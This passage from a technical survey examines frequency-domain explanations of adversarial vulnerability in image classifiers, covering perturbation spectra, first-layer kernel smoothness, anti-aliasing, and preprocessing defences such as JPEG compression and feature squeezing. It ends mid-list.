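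Maiya's group argues that the high-frequency view became popular through bad inference. Blurring an attacked image restored some accuracy, so people concluded that the perturbation had been high-frequency. The converse test, removing the low frequencies, is impossible because it destroys most of what identifies the object. Much of the early work also used only CIFAR-10, where the conclusion is closest to true. When the group repeated one of Wang, Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements on the two larger datasets, even ordinary networks depended mainly on low frequencies.

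Maiya and colleagues disagree with Yin's group less than it seems. They report that training on low-frequency perturbations makes a network robust to low frequencies, and they attribute the opposite view to Yin's group, whose finding was narrower. When Yin's group trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in actual fog. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Matching the spectrum wasn't enough to make the network robust to fog, because fog has structure that the noise lacks.

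Maiya's group also measured which frequencies networks need for accuracy. They deleted frequencies at random during training, then tested the networks on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the spectrum lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had almost no effect on accuracy on the two larger datasets. On ImageNet, a filter can therefore remove high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but those are the frequencies an attacker needs least, and the vulnerable frequencies matter too much for accuracy to be removed. High-frequency attacks work best on CIFAR-10, but high frequencies also matter more for accuracy there than on ImageNet.

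### The network matters as well as the data

Maiya and colleagues concluded that the dataset alone accounts for the pattern. Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on low-pass filtered images, averaging the spectra of PGD perturbations against each. The spectra differed considerably between networks, even when the dataset was the same. For the network trained on filtered CIFAR-10 images, the perturbations were mostly inside the square of frequencies that the filter had kept.

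That network comes closest in these measurements to testing Yin's prediction. It had learned to classify from low frequencies alone and got 92.0% of clean images right. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, it got 0.05%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network and 51.7% for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it got 0%. The group placed no filter in front of the network during the attack, so this doesn't test a complete defence. But the perturbation had moved into the passband even without a filter, so adding one would have left most of it intact.

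The work of Krishnamachari and colleagues explains why attacks move in this way. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, apply a Fourier transform, and add up the power at each distance from the centre. If $F(u,v)$ is the transformed gradient, the sensitivity at distance $k$ is

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}.$$

The group proves that transforming the pixel gradient gives the same result as differentiating with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, so $P_k$ measures the network's response to each band. PGD builds its perturbation from the same gradient and, as expected, the perturbation's spectrum closely resembled the network's sensitivity across bands.

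The researchers then added a training penalty that made networks respond mainly to middle frequencies, and PGD perturbations against those networks were concentrated at middle frequencies too. Because the researchers changed the sensitivity themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that sensitivity affects which frequencies perturbations use. Without the penalty, sensitivity peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, at middle frequencies on ImageNet, and at low frequencies on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

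Two measurements disagree about CIFAR-100. Krishnamachari's group found that CIFAR-100 networks, like CIFAR-10 networks, were most sensitive to high frequencies. Huang's group split finished perturbations into low and high parts and added one part at a time. The low part did more damage on CIFAR-100, while the high part did more on CIFAR-10. The first method uses the size of the gradient at an image, which describes the effect of very small changes. A perturbation of 8/255 may be large enough for the gradient to change, so the two methods can rank frequencies differently.

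The network's influence comes partly from its architecture. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, trace the tendency towards high-frequency perturbations to the small grids of weights in convolutional layers. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies. Small grids therefore respond to frequencies across the spectrum, including high ones, and stacking layers strengthens the effect.

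To test this, the group hid a faint class-revealing signal in CIFAR-10 images at low, middle or high frequencies. Every type of network learned to use the low-frequency signal. When the signal was at high frequencies, a linear network with three layers of small convolutions reached 98% accuracy, compared with 41% for a fully connected network of the same depth and 55% for one with small grids whose weights differed from place to place. So the bias toward high frequencies requires both small grids and reuse of the same weights across the image. It also depends on the data, since the group found no such bias on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where fine detail is useless. Larger grids made perturbations less high-frequency, but the networks remained about as easy to attack.

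### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and learns which patches should influence one another, instead of sliding small grids over the pixels as a convolutional network does. If small convolutions cause high-frequency perturbations, perturbations against transformers should have less high-frequency energy. Ortega Caro's group found that on CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against transformers had more low-frequency energy than those against a convolutional network of similar accuracy. Smaller patches shifted the energy back toward high frequencies.

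Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar result by applying a low-pass filter to finished adversarial images and gradually widening its passband. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose at first as the objects became recognisable, peaked at about 40%, and then fell to zero as the rest of the perturbation came through. For three transformers, the decline began at lower frequencies. Even with a narrow passband, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean images filtered in the same way.

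Chen's group infer that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, but their results are not very encouraging. Even though the attacks took no account of the filter, the best passband still left about 60% of the images misclassified, partly because the networks were unfamiliar with filtered images. The same experiment suggests that a low-pass filter would help transformers less, because more of the harmful perturbation lies in the frequencies the filter keeps.

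Not all transformers are most sensitive to low frequencies, and not all convolutional networks to high ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ImageNet transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Training also matters. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) tested a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, and it responded to attacks more like a convolutional network than like other transformers.

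### Does relying on low frequencies make a network robust?

Robust networks often rely more on low frequencies, which suggests that pushing a network towards low frequencies would make it more robust. Shao's group examined this idea with networks they had trained to imitate human brain activity, recorded while people looked at the same pictures. Across these networks and their controls, robustness fell as the share of perturbation power in the highest frequency band rose (rank correlation −0.81). Robustness rose with the share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87), but it correlated most strongly with the share between 28 and 56 cycles per image (0.98), a band that human object recognition depends on.

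When the group trained networks to rely on the 28–56 band, they became less robust, so the near-perfect correlation did not indicate cause. Training networks to imitate brain activity also improved robustness more than the low-frequency training described earlier, while shifting the frequencies they relied on much less. The researchers conclude that the shift is mostly a by-product of whatever makes those networks robust.

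Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, studied classifiers built on the internal features of a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. Like adversarially trained networks, these classifiers were less sensitive to high frequencies. They withstood small perturbations better than ordinary networks did, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) used noise to measure the range of frequencies that a network needs for recognition, and found that it was two to four times as wide as in people. Adversarial training made networks more robust and widened this range further, so it does more than shift their reliance toward lower frequencies.

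### One attack's spectrum does not bound the others

All the spectra above describe perturbations that particular attacks produced. Yin's group warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbations.

A Fourier coefficient describes a wave in the image. Its magnitude is the wave's strength, and its phase sets where the crests fall. Kim's group attacked the same networks by altering pixels, magnitudes or phases, and compared the attacks at equal image quality. Altering pixels worked best against two convolutional networks, and altering phases worked best against most of the transformers. The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies on a convolutional network and mainly low frequencies on transformers. Testing only with the usual pixel attack would have overestimated the transformers' robustness.

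In one of their experiments on the convolutional network, a phase attack restricted to high frequencies beat the same attack without the restriction. The unrestricted attack could have used any perturbation available to the restricted one, so its search must have missed better perturbations. The spectrum of even a strong attack can therefore mislead, because it reflects the search procedure as well as the network's weaknesses.

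Attackers can also use methods that favour low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes one that alters an image's compressed code in a generative model, then turns the code back into pixels with the model's decoder. The decoder produces smooth changes, so most of the perturbations' energy was close to frequency zero, while attacks made directly on pixels spread theirs over a wider range. A low-pass filter designed from the spectra of pixel attacks would let most of this perturbation through.

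*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compares low- and high-frequency attacks most directly, using models that take both images and text. It restricted PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255 to either low or high frequencies. On 400 images, the low-frequency attack succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency attack 82%. The images were not filtered before reaching the models, but a low-pass filter is designed to preserve low-frequency content like these perturbations.

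## Measurements of what trained first layers already filter

The first layer of a convolutional network already filters the image, because it applies small grids of weights, called kernels, in the same way that a blur does. If a blur made classification more robust, the first layer could in principle have learned one during training. A defender who adds a filter therefore needs to know whether it does anything the first layer couldn't, and what the first layer does without it.

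### Merging a filter into the first layer

Let $g$ be the filter's kernel, $k$ a first-layer kernel, $x$ the image and $*$ convolution. Convolution is associative, so

$$k * (g * x) = (k * g) * x.$$

Filtering the image with $g$ and then applying the layer's kernel $k$ gives the same result as applying the merged kernel $k * g$ to the raw image, although pixels near the border can differ slightly depending on how the software pads the image. If $g$ is $a$ pixels wide and $k$ is $b$ pixels wide, the merged kernel is $a + b - 1$ pixels wide.

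On a single row of pixels, merging a blur with weights $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and an edge detector $(1, -1)$ gives the kernel $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, a wider and gentler edge detector. The original detector responds most strongly to the finest possible pattern, but the blur removes that pattern, so the merged kernel doesn't respond to it.

A 5 by 5 blur followed by a 3 by 3 kernel is equivalent to a single 7 by 7 kernel. That merged kernel has 49 weights per colour channel, but only nine can vary independently, and the blur determines the rest. A network with 7 by 7 kernels and no blur could learn all of these merged kernels and many others. So the filter restricts what the network can learn and adds no new ability, provided the first layer's kernels are large enough. A sharp-edged low-pass mask can also be merged in principle, but it needs a kernel as large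 as the image, which an ordinary first layer doesn't have. JPEG compression can't be merged this way because it isn't linear.

A constraint can still be useful if training wouldn't choose it unprompted, as Bhagoji and his co-authors argued for linear transformations.

### What ordinary training puts there

According to Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Yosinski and colleagues found much the same kernels in early layers whatever the task or dataset. Some are Gabor filters, short patches of stripes that fade out at the sides and respond to edges at one angle and scale. Others are colour blobs, which respond to the average colour of a small area.

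An ordinary first layer contains low-pass filters, because its colour-blob filters act as small blurs. It also contains filters that detect fine edges, and later layers receive the output of both.

Training keeps the fine edges because they help predict the label. Wang and colleagues, who split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts, also tested their network during training on low-pass filtered copies of its training images. After one pass through the data, it labelled about 40% of the most heavily filtered copies correctly. It learned the high frequencies later, as it reduced its remaining errors.

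They then shuffled the labels, so that no part of an image predicted its label and the network had to memorise every label. It needed 300 passes instead of 100, and it learned almost nothing from the lowest frequencies alone. Networks therefore seem to start with low frequencies because those predict the label best, not because the architecture prevents them from using other frequencies.

Common training methods can strengthen a network's reliance on fine detail. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard spread, made the network better at using both low and high frequencies. Wang's group suggest that it amplifies high-frequency signals otherwise too faint to learn from. In line with this, it helped less when they trained on low-pass filtered images.

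Fine detail also matters for locating objects. When the same group low-pass filtered photographs for a network that does this, the network's average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5%, probably because small objects blur away. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, some objects became easier to recognise, and the researchers found no obvious reason why.

### Smoother kernels

Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on faint detail. Wang's group compared the 3 by 3 first-layer kernels of an ordinary ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, with those of an adversarially trained one. Neighbouring weights were more alike in the adversarially trained network. A kernel whose weights change gradually has little high-frequency content, so by the convolution theorem it passes on little of the image's high-frequency content. The researchers restrict this argument to the first layer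 because later kernels don't operate on the image itself.

They then tried to get the benefit without the training. They took a finished network and mixed each first-layer weight with its eight neighbours:

$$w_{i,j} \leftarrow w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)} w_{h,k}.$$

With $\rho = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\rho = 1$ each weight becomes the sum of itself and its neighbours. This operation convolves the kernel with a small blur and keeps the central 3 by 3 weights, so by the merging identity it is nearly the same as placing a blur in front of a network that never trained with one.

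The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly, with $\rho = 1$ for the smoothed versions. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8 | 33.7 | 13.1 |

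Smoothing the ordinary network lowered its clean accuracy by 22 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 8 points, to 8.6%. That is still worse than giving every image the same label, which would be right 10% of the time under any attack. The formula adds weights without dividing by their number, so the smoothed kernels also produce much larger outputs than the later layers were trained on, which may explain part of the loss in clean accuracy.

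Wang's group stress that the smoothed ordinary network beat the adversarially trained one at the largest budget. This was true under PGD, where their accuracies were 7.8% and 3.8%, but always guessing the same class would have done better than either. At 0.03, the budget used in the adversarial training, smoothing made the adversarially trained network worse. They conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that smooth kernels aren't always enough to make a network robust.

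ResNet-18's kernels are so small that their smoothness is hard to judge by eye. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) examined larger ones in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They adversarially trained three networks on ImageNet and compared each with a normally trained version. One was AlexNet, whose first layer has 64 kernels of 11 by 11 pixels. They paired each kernel in the normal AlexNet with the most similar kernel in the robust one. The robust kernels were visibly smoother and less varied, and the counterparts of colourful edge detectors were often black and white.

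Total variation measures smoothness by adding up the differences between neighbouring values, so it is low for a smooth pattern. Averaged over the convolutional layers, it fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Yet the robust ResNet-50 withstood PGD best of the three, with 36% accuracy against 31% for GoogLeNet and 22% for AlexNet. This suggests that average smoothness is not the main source of robustness.

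Chen and colleagues also tested whether the smoother kernels block noise. They fed both versions of AlexNet clean photographs and copies with mild random noise, and measured the total variation of the first layer's output. The noise made the output rougher in the ordinary network but hardly changed it in the robust one, even though the robust network had never trained on that kind of noise. This is good evidence that the robust network's first layer filters noise, but random noise is a much easier test than an attack.

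Robust networks also differed from ordinary ones beyond the first layer, and copying the smooth kernels alone leaves these differences out. Robust networks had more units that detect colours and textures and fewer that detect whole objects. Some test images combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. When a network named one of the two objects, robust networks chose the one matching the outline about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary networks.

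### Kernels that act as thresholds

In the largest comparison, Gavrikov and Keuper collected 71 robust models with 13 architectures from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and compared their 3 by 3 kernels with those of ordinary networks of the same design. The robust models contained more than 600 million kernels. The differences grew with depth, but the first layer also differed sharply. Adding the second layer's kernels to the comparison made that early difference disappear.

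Almost all the robust models had many first-layer kernels that added up the colour channels at a single pixel. A kernel that is nonzero at only one pixel contains all spatial frequencies equally, so it passes fine and coarse patterns alike and isn't a low-pass filter.

Gavrikov and Keuper propose that these kernels work together with the ReLU that follows them, which replaces negative values with zero. If the network subtracts a constant before the ReLU, every pixel below a certain brightness becomes zero, and small changes to those pixels vanish. For one robust network, they plotted the difference between the layer's output on clean and attacked images. The perturbation had disappeared from some regions, such as the cat or the background, but remained in others. The thresholding role is still a hypothesis, since they didn't remove these kernels to see whether robustness fell.

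The finding also covers only the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Gavrikov and Keuper left out the first layers of ImageNet networks because those layers use larger kernels, although they expect to find something similar there. For large photographs, the evidence on first layers is the smoothing that Chen's group found.

In the last layers, the kernels of ordinary networks mostly resembled Gaussian blurs, while those of robust networks were more varied. This is evidence against a simple link between blur and robustness.

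Mądry and colleagues had already found thresholds in a network small enough to inspect by hand. Their adversarially trained classifier for MNIST digits used only 3 of its 32 first-layer kernels, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. With the ReLU, each one computes

$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

for a pixel value $x$ and two learned constants. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The attacker's budget was 0.3. A black background pixel can rise to 0.3 at most, and the output stays at zero, so the attacker gains nothing by changing it. A grey pixel at 0.6 can move anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and the output then ranges from 0 to 0.4.

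Thresholds suit MNIST because most of each image is black. Photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so any threshold leaves many of them exposed to perturbations. This is consistent with the partial clean-up that Gavrikov and Keuper saw.

Mądry's group also found that adversarial training had left the second layer with few non-zero weights, which had a wide range of values, and had biased the output layer against certain classes, perhaps those that attackers could most easily imitate. All these changes looked like sensible tricks that a person might have designed, so the researchers built them into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the hand-built network on every test image, while the adversarially trained network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

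### Networks designed to filter

Altering a trained network is a harsh test because its later layers were trained on the original signals. Several groups have instead built filtering into the network before training it.

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, enlarged the first layer of a ResNet-20 from 16 kernels of 3 by 3 pixels to 256 kernels of 15 by 15, and added max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Kernels this size are large enough to combine a blur with an edge detector. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 60.0% under PGD and from 12.4% to 55.1% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 83.1%.

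These gains are large, but the perturbation budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. PGD with 40 steps also did slightly less damage than single-step FGSM, which suggests that the researchers could have tuned PGD better, so the AutoAttack figure is more reliable. They report beating adversarial training, but they took the adversarial training result from another group, who had trained for a budget of 8/255. Training for that budget lowers clean accuracy in exchange for resistance to larger perturbations than a test at 1/255 applies. On ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues found that the new layer was not enough on its own, so they added adversarial training.

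JPEG's cosine transform can also serve as a first layer, because it is equivalent to a convolution with fixed 8 by 8 kernels that moves eight pixels at a time. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the early layers of several networks with this transform. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 0.01 (about 2.6/255) rose from 14.4% to 31.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

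This layer keeps all 64 coefficients of each block, and the transform preserves $\ell_2$ length, so the perturbation reaches the next layer at full size. Any gain must come from how the remaining layers train on coefficients instead of pixels. Liao and colleagues swapped some of the fixed kernels for learned ones and traced most of the benefit to the low-frequency channels. When they limited the change to each coefficient instead of each pixel, the same network's accuracy fell to 5.6% at a limit of 0.003 and to zero at 0.01. The coefficient and pixel attacks were not comparable in size, however, because a limit of 0.003 on coefficients allowed pixel changes of up to 0.122, which people can see.

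### BlurNet

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) blurs the first layer's output instead of the input image to defend a small traffic-sign classifier against stickers. The attacker may change only certain patches of a stop sign, but may change them a lot, to make the classifier label it as a different sign. The stickers were hard to spot in the frequency spectrum of the whole image, but they produced sharp spikes in the first layer's output maps, which a blur would flatten.

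Raju and Lipasti first ran a transfer attack, using stickers computed on the undefended network. The attack succeeded on 90% of 40 stop-sign images without a filter, 67.5% with a 5 by 5 blur on the image, and 17.5% with a 5 by 5 blur on the feature maps. The network with blurred feature maps also misclassified one in eight clean signs.

The order of two convolutions doesn't matter, so if the layer kept full resolution, blurring the maps immediately after the convolution would have the same effect as blurring the image. The advantage must therefore come from either the ReLU or a reduction in resolution. If each step on the map covers two pixels of the image, a blur on the map reaches about twice as far as the same blur on the image. That would fit another result, in which a 3 by 3 blur on the maps did about as well as a 5 by 5 blur on the image (65% against 67.5%).

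To recover the lost accuracy, they trained networks to produce smooth maps. One version penalised the maps' total variation in the training loss, and another penalised the difference between each map and its moving average. For any target sign, an attacker with full access to the weights succeeded at most 17.5% of the time against the first version and 10% against the second, compared with 20% against adversarial training.

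Raju and Lipasti also designed adaptive attacks that minimise the same penalty as the defender. These raised the attack success rate against the moving-average version from 10% to 47.5%, so most of its apparent protection was an artefact of the earlier attack. Against the total-variation version, the rate rose only from 17.5% to 20%, a difference of one image. They call this version truly robust and treat 20% as an upper bound.

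An attack can't establish an upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist, and there are signs that one did. The adaptive attack changed the images only about a fifth as much as the earlier one, so it probably could have changed them more. Against networks with a 7 by 7 blur on the maps, the adaptive attack at first did worse than the ordinary one (20% versus 30%), and it reached 35% only after the researchers confined it to lower frequencies.

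They also tried PGD at 8/255 over the whole image, and it succeeded every time against every version. They had designed the defence for isolated spikes and accept that it doesn't work against attackers who can change any pixel.

### Aliasing

Signal-processing engineers would insist on a low-pass filter before a network shrinks its maps, which it often does by keeping only every second value. By the sampling theorem, a grid can represent only patterns that take more than two grid steps to repeat. If finer patterns are present when the network discards values, they turn into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing.

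Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, show how an attacker could use this. For example, a layer might subtract from each pixel its right-hand neighbour and keep every second result. The attacker adds $+e, -e, +e, -e$ along the row, the finest possible pattern and a nearly invisible one. This changes the differences by $+2e, -2e, +2e$ and so on, and the layer keeps only the positive changes, so its output shifts by $2e$ everywhere. By varying the strength of the fine pattern across the image, the attacker can add any pattern they choose to the output.

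The strongest argument for filtering early is that a blur applied before the layer discards values would delete the pattern. Afterward, nothing can distinguish the false signal from a real one.

*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) describes how network designers gradually stopped using such filters. Early networks averaged neighbouring values, a crude low-pass filter, before shrinking a feature map. Later networks dropped the averaging because other methods scored better. The paper also notes that convolutional layers could in principle learn the missing filters, but according to Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, its experiments showed that this ability doesn't prevent aliasing in practice.

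Aliasing is associated with adversarial vulnerability. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites measurements showing less aliasing in the downsampling layers of robust networks than in those of ordinary ones. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) links aliasing to a failure of adversarial training with FGSM. This training takes little compute, but it can collapse and leave a network that resists FGSM but no stronger attack. One of Mądry's networks, for example, had 90.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Aliasing increased when the collapse occurred, and downsampling the feature maps with a proper low-pass filter prevented the collapse. The filter reduced the compute needed for adversarial training but did not replace it.

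Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested whether removing aliasing is enough to defend against adversarial perturbations. They added a blur before every downsampling step and modified the ReLUs, which create new high frequencies. They also tested a plain five-pixel blur in front of an otherwise normal network. The attacker had full access and computed gradients through all the filters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

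| Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur before the first layer | 90.8 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| Anti-aliasing throughout | 87.4 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |

Blurring the image before it entered the network helped at the smallest perturbation budget but had no effect at the standard one. The ReLUs create new high frequencies, so filtering the image can't prevent aliasing deeper in the network. Filtering throughout the network worked much better, but it was still far less effective than adversarial training at 8/255.

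On the larger images of TinyImageNet, blurring the input made almost no difference to robust accuracy, even at a perturbation size of 2/255 (4.2% against 4.0%). Anti-aliasing throughout the network reached 21.8% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy from 66.6% to 48.5%. Adversarial training did better on both, with 45.4% robust accuracy and 55.6% clean accuracy.

Anti-aliasing was most useful when combined with adversarial training. Adding it to the first two blocks of the adversarially trained TinyImageNet network raised accuracy under the strongest $\ell_2$ attack from 26.3% to 47.1%, although the training had used only $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Accuracy under the strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack fell by about three percentage points.

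### Which layers robustness depends on

Early layers matter for robustness despite these failures. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided networks into six modules, reset some of them, and retrained those while holding the others fixed. Adversarially retraining only the early modules of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made it much more robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. When they instead gave the first two modules of a robust network ordinary training, it lost its robustness, while its clean accuracy barely changed.

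This is evidence of cause, which a comparison of finished kernels can't provide. Copying the first layer isn't enough, however. In a layer-by-layer version with ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest single gain, but the gains continued until about the seventh layer. On ImageNet the middle modules were important too.

Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the signals inside an ordinary network on clean and attacked images. The signals differed noticeably after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Adversarial training brought the two sets back together by adjusting several layers at once against perturbations aimed at the network being trained. Smoothing a kernel by hand or blurring the input instead applies a fixed filter, chosen by guessing what such training would produce. Smooth filters accompany robustness in many networks and probably contribute to it, but at perturbation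 budgets near 8/255 they have not produced it without adversarial training.

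## Tests against attackers who do not know about the filter

In most early tests of preprocessing defences, researchers computed a perturbation against the classifier alone, filtered the perturbed image, and counted how often the classifier recovered the right label. Filters often did well, which made preprocessing look promising. But these tests were much easier to pass than tests in which the attacker computes gradients through the filter. A blur gives almost no protection against that kind of attack at a perturbation size of 8/255.

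Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any one attack, so a test like this gives an upper limit on the filtered classifier's robustness. That limit can be far too high. In the four-pixel example, the old perturbation did only a quarter as much damage as the best new one.

### JPEG compression

Dziugaite and colleagues used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation images. They then saved the attacked images as JPEG files at quality 75 out of 100 and classified them again.

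| Budget | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression roughly doubled accuracy at every budget, but at 10/255 the network still got five images in six wrong.

The same researchers tested whether any change of the same size would have worked as well. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels, and added them back. The network's average confidence in its original label fell even further. JPEG's benefit therefore depends on which pixels it changes and in which direction.

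Other early results were similar. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), a preliminary analysis, reported that JPEG greatly reduced the effects of attacks, especially when an ensemble combined several predictions. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* found that JPEG2000 worked better than JPEG against FGSM and its multi-step version, particularly at high compression. Larger perturbations were harder to remove. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which even JPEG at quality 10 reversed at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with perturbations of 16/255.

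### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi tested simpler transformations, which they called feature squeezers. They reasoned that images contain far more distinctions than a classifier needs, and that merging similar images leaves an attacker fewer options.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For values $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $i$ bits,

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,x\right)}{2^i - 1}.$$

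Rounding pixel values to four bits makes a perturbation coarser but does not reliably make it smaller. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. A pixel of 120 rounds to 119. Raising it by 7 has no effect, because 127 also rounds to 119, but raising it by 8 gives 128, which rounds to 136, a change of 17. Over many pixels with varied starting values, a shift of 8 moves about 8 pixels in 17 by a full step and leaves the others unchanged, so the average shift is still about 8.

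Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels while keeping edges sharp. If a window contains the values 50, 51, 52 and 255, averaging gives 102, but the median filter used by Xu and colleagues gives 52, because it takes the larger of the two middle values. They also tested non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area.

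The attacker knew the network's weights but did not know about the squeezing, and ran eleven attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. The table shows five of these attacks on an ImageNet network. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, like PGD without the random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The $\ell_0$ version of C&W minimises the number of changed pixels, here to about 0.3% of the image, but may change each one a lot.

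| Attack | $\ell_2$ size of perturbation | Accuracy, no filter | 4-bit depth | 2 by 2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.0 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| I-FGSM | 1.4 | 0% | 4% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 0.7 | 11% | 44% | 72% |
| C&W, $\ell_2$ | 0.7 | 10% | 84% | 81% |
| C&W, $\ell_0$ | 6.8 | 0% | 38% | 85% |

On ordinary images the cost was small. The median filter lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.4%, and four-bit rounding lowered it to 68.0%.

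The filters did best against the more sophisticated attacks and badly against FGSM, the simplest attack. Attack researchers rated DeepFool and C&W highly because they fool a network with very small changes, but very small changes are also easy to undo. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes this point about the C&W attacks. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 has no reason to stop at the smallest perturbation that fools the unfiltered network, so high accuracy against C&W in a test like this is weak evidence of robustness at a fixed budget.

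The $\ell_0$ attack is an exception to the pattern that larger perturbations are harder to filter out. Its perturbation is large but consists of scattered extreme pixels, which a median filter removes.

On MNIST digits, rounding each pixel to a single bit raised accuracy from 9% to 87% under I-FGSM and from 0% to 100% under the $\ell_\infty$ version of C&W. The cut-off at 0.5 works like the thresholds that Mądry's adversarially trained network learned. It blocks small changes to nearly black or white pixels, whether or not the attacker knows about it, but not changes to grey ones. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can build an image entirely from the values 0.49 and 0.51 that looks plain grey to a person but becomes any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses after rounding.

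They don't propose using a single squeezer as a defence, partly for that reason. They also considered the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results too weak for this even if attackers never adapted. They use squeezing to detect attacks instead. The system classifies an image before and after squeezing, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \|f(x) - f(g(x))\|_1.$$

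The score runs from 0, if the predictions are identical, to 2, if the network is certain of a different class each time. The system rejects images whose score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to reject about 5% of legitimate images. With several squeezers combined, the system caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet.

Those averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 98% to 100% of the C&W images but only 21% of the FGSM images, and on ImageNet it caught 43% of the FGSM images. Seven of the nine attacks behind the ImageNet average look for minimal perturbations, so an operator who faced mostly FGSM would see a detection rate well below that average.

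### Total variation, quilting and cropping

Guo and colleagues ran the most ambitious of these studies. They wanted transformations that would be hard to evade even for an attacker who knew about them, and they tested five on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Two were JPEG at quality 75 and rounding to three bits. The other three were new as defences or more elaborate:

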